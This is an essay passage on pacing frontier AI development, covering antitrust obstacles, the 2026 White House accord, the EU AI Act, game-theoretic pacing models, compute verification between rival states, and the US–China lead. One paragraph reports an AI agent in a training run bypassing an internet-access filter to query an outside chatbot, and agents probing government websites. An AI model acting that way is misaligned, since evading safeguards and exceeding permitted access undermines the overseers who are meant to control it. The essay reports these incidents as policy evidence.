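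Alaga and Schuett say that a pause must slow capabilities research as well as deployment to prevent such a jump, though elsewhere in the paper they are less certain that developers should stop related research. Another option is to lift the restriction in stages. For example, the first model after a pause could use at most 1.5x the effective compute of the last model evaluators assessed, with a new assessment before each further step. Reaching 3.9x would take four steps. Evaluators would have to keep working during the pause to know which chips the company had bought and what data it had made.

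### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal *per se*, which means they won't consider any justification for it. A promise between rivals to stop developing products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

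Felstead finds that the legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement, but a formal agreement to pause is very risky. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement.

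A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an association of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and possible triple damages.

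Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that embedded evaluators don't require coordination between competitors. The law firm also thinks companies would be legally safer agreeing to fund safety research together, while each sets its own development schedule, than agreeing to slow down. That is sound legal advice, but it leaves out the agreement to slow down, which is what would pace frontier development.

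Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. They may both be right, since companies might not need a waiver to share information about a security flaw but might need one to agree on when to train the next model.

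On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The allegations are unproven, but the lawsuit will make other companies more careful about praising each other's pacing plans in public.

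The waiver has little support in the government. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests.

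Felstead prefers a law that requires companies to stop when they cross a specified threshold. A company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The law could also solve the problem of enforcement, which a waiver would leave to the companies.

### What the accord and the laws provide

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

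President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord says its measures could later become law. For now, an evaluator's finding would go to a committee of the company's own board, which need not tell anyone outside the company.

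The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a serious risk. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model, itself or through experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run. A company could also keep using a model in its American offices after withdrawing it from the EU.

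State laws in the United States deal mainly with disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days. At the present rate of progress, the length of task a model can do grows about 2% in three days and 9% in 15, so models would improve little between a company learning of an incident and either reporting deadline. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. A public register would help companies and regulators choose an evaluator, but it would not require any company to give one access.

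| Measure | Access for outside evaluators | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, on terms each company agrees with its own evaluator | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the Commission and experts it appoints | Not expressly, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | No embedded evaluators | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Depends on the rules that would follow the pause | Yes, a general pause until federal rules are in place |
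| Amodei's outline (proposed) | Yes, with employee-like access | Yes, for the authorities |

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Thezvi also quotes him as saying that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. An evaluator's finding would then matter even if no regulator acted on it, because a company that had ignored a written warning would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

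The new Congress may be more willing to act. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. An AI bill would need 60 votes to pass the Senate, which the podcast's host thinks is possible. However, Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress have a better chance. Both would help evaluators find breaches, but neither would give anyone the power to stop a training run.

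The AI Futures Project says the US government could today require companies to pace development, with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no law gives anyone that power. The June export controls suggest that the government can find legal grounds to restrict a finished model, but they don't show that it could order a company to stop training one.

### Who should set the pace

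Many critics think the leading companies are writing rules that suit them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, says the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the bid for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they hinder the company. Karpf compares voluntary evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

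Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei answered similar criticism in August by saying Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". His June framework partly supports this, because its thresholds for compute and for revenue or research spending would exempt most smaller firms. But Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its essays. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In October, the company's lobbyists backed an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger.

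Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he suggests a fair test in which someone writes the strong bill Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. A regulator that could stop any training run could favour one company or punish another, though officials can already put severe pressure on a company, as Anthropic found in June. A law could limit the regulator's power by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a right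 of appeal to a court. It could also keep the evaluator separate from the official who orders the stop, so that abusing the power would take more than one person. These safeguards would not help if the regulator never used its powers because the government wanted it to go easy on the industry.

Others think pacing is far too weak. According to Common Dreams, Senator Sanders says a driver speeding towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI argues that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. He has a point, because a waiting period limits only one cause of the acceleration, and Amodei's other measures would slow a company only if an authority used them. If superhuman AI is too dangerous to build at any speed, building it more slowly only postpones the disaster.

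A ban would still need much of the same oversight and enforcement. Someone would have to decide which models counted as superhuman, look for companies that kept building them in secret, and stop those companies before they finished. Congress would also have to write the federal rules that would end the Sanders–Casar pause and decide who could check compliance. People who disagree about whether the pause should ever end could still agree to give evaluators access and a regulator the power to act on what the evaluators find.

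## What happens to pacing when compliance cannot be checked

Suppose two developers must each choose between pacing and racing, and neither can see what the other is doing. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one paces, it gets 0 and the racer gets 3. These numbers are illustrative, but companies that take the danger seriously could plausibly rank the outcomes in this order, with pacing together as the best and pacing alone as the worst.

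Let p be the probability that the other developer paces. Pacing has an expected payoff of 4p, because it yields nothing if the other developer races. Racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least 2/3. A developer that is only 60% sure its rival will pace should race, although both would be better off if both paced.

Now suppose each developer has an 80% chance of detecting that the other is racing, and responds at once by racing too. A developer that paces against a racer gets 2 if it notices and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 1.6. A developer that races against a pacer gets 2 if the other notices and 3 if not, an average of 2.2. If the other developer paces with probability p, pacing is now worth 4p + 1.6(1 − p) = 1.6 + 2.4p, and racing is worth 2.2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.2p. Pacing is the better choice when p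 exceeds 0.4/2.2, or about 18%.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, pacing is never the better choice without detection. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, where p is the chance that the other side paces, and this is more than the 4p from pacing for any possible p. With an 80% chance of detection, racing against a pacer is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 on average, so racing overall is worth 2 + 0.6p. Pacing is worth 1.6 + 2.4p, because a pacer who detects racing can race too, and it becomes the better choice when p is above 0.4/1.8, or about 22%.

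| Chance of detecting a racer | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Pacing never pays |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

Detection protects a developer that paces by letting it stop before it falls far behind, and it also reduces what the other developer gains by racing. When racing alone is worth 3, the protection matters more. By itself, it would let a developer pace if it were 29% confident that the other would too, rather than 67%. When racing alone is worth 5, protection by itself doesn't help, because a developer would race even if it were certain that the other would pace.

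The example is a prisoner's dilemma when the payoff is 5 and a stag hunt when it is 3. In a stag hunt, each party wants to cooperate if the other will. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction, while the risk is 10% if neither country rushes. If extinction counts as zero, rushing alone is worth 50% of the value of a world the country leads, and holding back together is worth 90% of the value of a world neither leads. The country should therefore hold back with its rival if it values a world neither leads at more than about 56% of a world it leads.

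Carlsmith also points out that this fails when a government or company doesn't believe in the danger. It will race whatever it expects others to do, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Better detection cannot change its mind, though it would alert the others that it was racing.

The example leaves out the time it takes to respond. If payoffs build up evenly and a developer discovers the racing only halfway through, an 80% chance of detection is worth as much as a 40% chance of detecting it at the start. The required confidence then rises from 18% to 46%, or from 22% to 86% if racing alone has a payoff of 5. False alarms matter less in this example. If they ended mutual pacing in a tenth of cases, the required confidence would rise only from 18% to 20%.

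The game also leaves out other developers. If a company has two rivals that decide independently, and violations can't be detected, a company that needs to be 67% sure that both will pace must be about 82% sure of each. The game covers only one decision, although real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can build reputations. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and the game includes no payoff for the public, which bears much of the risk.

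### What companies have done without verification

Company policies already make caution depend on what rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 policy has a similar exception for when rivals release systems with weaker safeguards.

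Both exceptions are understandable, but a company needs information about its rivals to apply them properly. OpenAI's depends on a rival's release, which is public, and on that rival's safeguards, which are only partly public. Anthropic's depends on the size of its lead, which is hard to judge because outsiders may not have seen a rival's strongest models. A company that overestimates its rivals will conclude that it has no lead and will not slow down. An evaluator working inside both companies could correct that mistake if its contracts allowed it to report which company was ahead.

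OpenAI's pauses show that a company may slow down even when nobody can check. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Rodriguez (2026) calls the decision expensive and admirable. On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected this second pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

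No agreement required either pause. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because agents that break out of a test can damage the company's systems, its reputation and its position in court. In the two-developer example, if a fault in a developer's own model lowers the value of racing by 2, whatever the rival does, racing is worth only p while pacing is still worth 4p. Pacing is then the better choice however little the developer trusts its rival.

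But the pauses are weak evidence that companies would hold back for longer, or would hold back because of a danger that falls mostly on other people. OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had done enough to start again. Its rivals could rely only on its announcements, so they had little reason to slow down in return.

Unverified pauses may also become rarer as AI does more of the research. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. She estimates that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rival had automated all of its research, the pausing company could fall several months behind in that month. In the example, this would push the value of racing alone from 3 towards 5, where pacing is never the better choice unless there is a good chance of detecting a company that races.

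### Six ways to check a rival state

Limits are harder to verify between rival states than between rival companies. Rival states have no shared regulator, and neither side is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading laboratory. Politics is also an obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers".

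Baker and colleagues designed their system for this situation. They consider only large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months, and propose six layers of verification. Each one, fully developed, could in principle check compliance without the others:

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Reveals the most about how chips are used | Needs suppliers that both sides trust, and perhaps new chips |
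| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and look for undeclared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work done, and trusted chips repeat samples of it | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a separate trusted cluster |
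| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Simple, and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | May not need the other side's consent | Hard for a third party to confirm |

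The first three layers replace much of an inspector's work with a device. A state that would never let a foreign engineer read its training code might accept a sealed instrument that reports only whether the declared work matches the work done. The state would still have to let the other side examine the instrument, and it would worry about what else the instrument transmitted. China also has reason to distrust a security feature that an American company built into a chip, and the United States would feel the same about one from Huawei. The research tasks that Baker and colleagues list include finding a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design.

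Several weak layers could together give a good chance of detection. If each of the six independently had a 25% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.75^6, or 82%, about the same as in the two-developer example. But a state that could intimidate its researchers might defeat both whistleblowers and interviews, and the other four layers would give only a 68% chance. These percentages are also illustrative, since nobody has tested the layers against a state that was trying to cheat.

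States could introduce the layers that rely on people soonest. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably evade the technical layers until there is much more research and testing. They also warn that verification can itself cause harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power. A device that can switch off chips as well as monitor them would be especially dangerous if one government controlled it, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

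### What the UN's advisers think is possible

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reaches similar conclusions about which facts one state could prove to another. Researchers cannot yet inspect a model's internal workings well enough to show an outsider what it will do. The board thinks states could verify some other things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and running models, where the chips are, and where the training data came from. A treaty could therefore limit training compute sooner than it could limit a model's tendency to deceive.

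The board favours compute because frontier developers need a lot of it, large data centres are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Under one scheme that the board considers technically feasible, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run. The company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before letting the run begin.

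Reporting by compute suppliers would work best where the supplier is independent of the developer's government. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez describes Chinese developers' reliance on data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. A foreign supplier could have reported a run like that. At a state-controlled data centre in China, the supplier and the developer would answer to the same government.

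For states that don't trust each other's suppliers, the board describes several technical options:

- Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the test questions. The board doubts that it would withstand every attack by a state.
- Sealed power meters and network monitors could report how much energy chips used and how much they communicated, but not what they calculated. This might be enough to check a cap on compute, though not a rule that research staff must wait before using a new model.
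- New chips could prove almost any property of a calculation, or refuse to run a forbidden one. They would take a few years to design and install widely enough.
- Both states could build and guard a neutral data centre, and run the most sensitive tests there.

The experts the board cites disagree about hardware that could verify claims between states. The most optimistic expect it to cost tens of millions of dollars and be in large-scale production within two years, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The board suggests starting with self-reports and records protected by cryptography while the hardware is developed. That seems sensible, but self-reports are the evidence a rival has the least reason to believe, so these first steps could support only an agreement that neither side badly wanted to break.

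### Equipment now being tested

Some engineers are already testing ways to verify compliance, although experts still disagree. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes two pilot projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is connecting network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips and rerunning some of their computations to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put instruments on servers in a research cluster and invited a government-funded team to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

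Amodo gives three examples of claims that such systems might prove. The first is that a cluster is only running models, not training them, which an inspector would need to know during a pause. The second is that the model doing a company's internal research has passed certain tests. The third is that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has a commercial interest in optimism, and a rack is far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips. Still, its admission that it needs governments to say which claims matter most is useful, because some tools can prove only one kind of claim, and a government that decides on its rule late may find that nobody has built the right tool.

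Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up this research before it decides whether to pace AI development at all. They also want it to speed up diplomacy before then, to keep an agreement possible. Their third recommendation is to extend the American lead over China, to gain time and strengthen the US position in negotiations. The first two recommendations make an agreement easier, but the third might not, because China may suspect that the US wants to lock in its advantage.

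### Whether a treaty can limit only what others can see

The 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests, and the SALT missile limits of the 1970s covered only what other countries could check from a distance. The same rule would let an AI treaty limit large data centres, whose buildings and power supplies are visible, but not how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express objects that nobody has built the "speedometer" that the third level of Amodei's proposed agreement with China needs.

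Limits that cover only visible activity can still achieve something. The test ban ended American and Soviet nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which had been spreading radioactive fallout, but both countries went on testing underground for decades. The first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted more warheads. In the same way, a cap on data centres would probably lead developers to put more effort into algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

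But countries can later agree to limit things that were once hidden. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo cites the experiment as a model for AI. The scientists could take measurements that satellites could not because each government had agreed to let in the other's instruments. A treaty can therefore limit activities that can't be seen from outside, but only if each side accepts the access needed to check them.

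That experiment came 25 years after the test ban. If AI developers are right that their systems will soon do most AI research, governments have far less time. An early agreement would probably have to limit only large concentrations of compute. Governments would check compliance using intelligence, satellite images, and data on chip sales and power supplies. They could add rules about training and research as they tested the instruments and came to trust them.

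Self-improvement is also harder to limit than missile launchers because it can't be counted, and better instruments won't change that. Each side could count launchers and get a similar number, but two governments could read the same logs from a company and still disagree about how much its AI had sped up research, as METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests. They would do better to limit something countable that affects the speed, such as the compute a company uses for automated research or the number of days it must wait before using a new model.

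### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

A country might also slow down on its own. The usual objection is that its rival would use the time to overtake it. A commentary in The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which this can happen. In the case called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind sprints. In the model, the danger ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. The commentary therefore criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chip controls and a single sentence about sharing information on accidents with Beijing.

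In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, questioned the assumption that China would keep up its speed if American companies slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow closely. It compares these companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. They train their models on answers from American models (distillation) and buy data sets that have become cheaper since American companies first used them. They also learn from published research and sometimes from stolen secrets. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of this help.

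The leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress calculated from past trends that this alone should give the US a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months and distillation is worth about two doublings. This agrees with Rodriguez's statement that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

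The same arithmetic shows how much a limit on American compute might shorten the lead. If US companies gave up half their compute and China gave up none, the lead would fall from 13 months to just under 10. If they gave up three-quarters, it would fall to 6.5. A cut from 50% of compute to 5%, the size of the cut to capability research in Gan's scenario, would leave about two months. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or on automated research would reduce the lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. That may be true of a moderate restriction, but the strictest ones would leave very little margin.

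ChinaTalk is more confident about delaying releases. If distillation and similar methods save Chinese companies about six months, and American companies keep each new model private for six months longer, the Chinese companies lose roughly six months of fresh material to learn from. The gap between them might stay the same or even widen. But ChinaTalk itself says this isn't pacing, because the American companies would keep improving their models in private.

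How a research slowdown would affect the US lead depends on how much Chinese companies slowed down too. Suppose US companies made only six months' worth of progress in a year. If Chinese companies continued at their old speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. If losing American models to learn from cut Chinese progress by a quarter, to nine months' worth, the lead would shrink to four months. The lead would stay at seven months only if Chinese companies also slowed down by half. Nobody has measured how much they would slow down, and ChinaTalk's estimates of the gap are not enough to determine it.

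### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Even the present gap between American and Chinese models is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis from before June 2026 that found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because Chinese developers train their models on material that resembles the public questions. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their strongest models private for longer. A government that wanted to give up part of its lead would first need information about unreleased models in both countries to know how large that lead was.

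Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%. That ratio is about 5.3 rather than 16, though it compares whole countries instead of leading AI companies. At 3.25 months per doubling, it would imply a US lead of about eight months. The observed gap is seven months, so distillation and all other factors would have to explain a difference of only about one month.

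Researchers also disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI progress. It clearly works in experiments. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. Saif Khan, who worked on the Institute for Progress's proposals, thinks the gap between the US and China could almost double without distillation. But Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation mainly gives a model a good start in learning to reason and is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the known campaigns had mixed effects, and notes that nobody knows how much distillation by Chinese companies went undetected.

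Other kinds of copying probably don't make up for a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that even if a company learned a rival's method on the day of release, it might still need three months to train a new model with it, while the rival moved further ahead. Some Chinese companies also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy others' results.

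American companies' recent attempts to stop distillation offer a partial test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data collected by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning is less effective for programming, because a customer can still see which files the model edited and which tests it ran.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because of these measures. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Both claims come from unnamed people, and Moonshot has denied that its latest model's performance came from distillation. The claims suggest that Chinese companies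 depend on American technology, but they don't separate the effects of losing access to American models from those of losing chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' large-scale rental of advanced American chips abroad.

If the measures against distillation keep working, they will weaken part of ChinaTalk's argument. China would be further behind, which would give the US more time to use for a slowdown. But an American slowdown would hold Chinese companies back less, because they would already have lost most of the help it would take away.

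Chinese companies could also become more independent. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he said that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that analysts expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the shortage by 2027. Greater independence would also make verification harder, because moving a Chinese company's training from a rented cluster in Malaysia to Huawei chips at home takes it away from suppliers who might report it.

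China could also put more of its compute into one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which a Chinese national project has 10% of the world's AI compute and the largest American project has 15–20%. If a pacing rule took away half the American project's compute, it would have 7.5–10%, no more than the Chinese project.

### How large a lead is enough

Carlsmith calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead". It has the great advantage of needing nobody else's agreement, but it lasts only as long as the lead does. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of work on alignment. A lead of seven to nine months is too short for that unless China slows down as well, and even the 13 to 14 months that ChinaTalk gives for a lead without close following would only just cover one year.

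Amodei accepts this limit. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large it would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

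Qian thinks the fear of China often rests on advantages that matter little over the length of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips and memory. It educates many of the best researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She argues that if officials respond to each of these fears by asking for a larger lead first, they will never find the right time to slow down.

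A government could avoid this by deciding in advance how much of its lead it would give up. It might keep a pacing rule in place while American models stayed at least four months ahead on private tests, and review the rule if the lead fell below that. Evaluators inside the American companies could report how far unreleased models had advanced. The government would have to judge Chinese progress from public models and intelligence, so it would need a larger margin than if Chinese companies also admitted evaluators.
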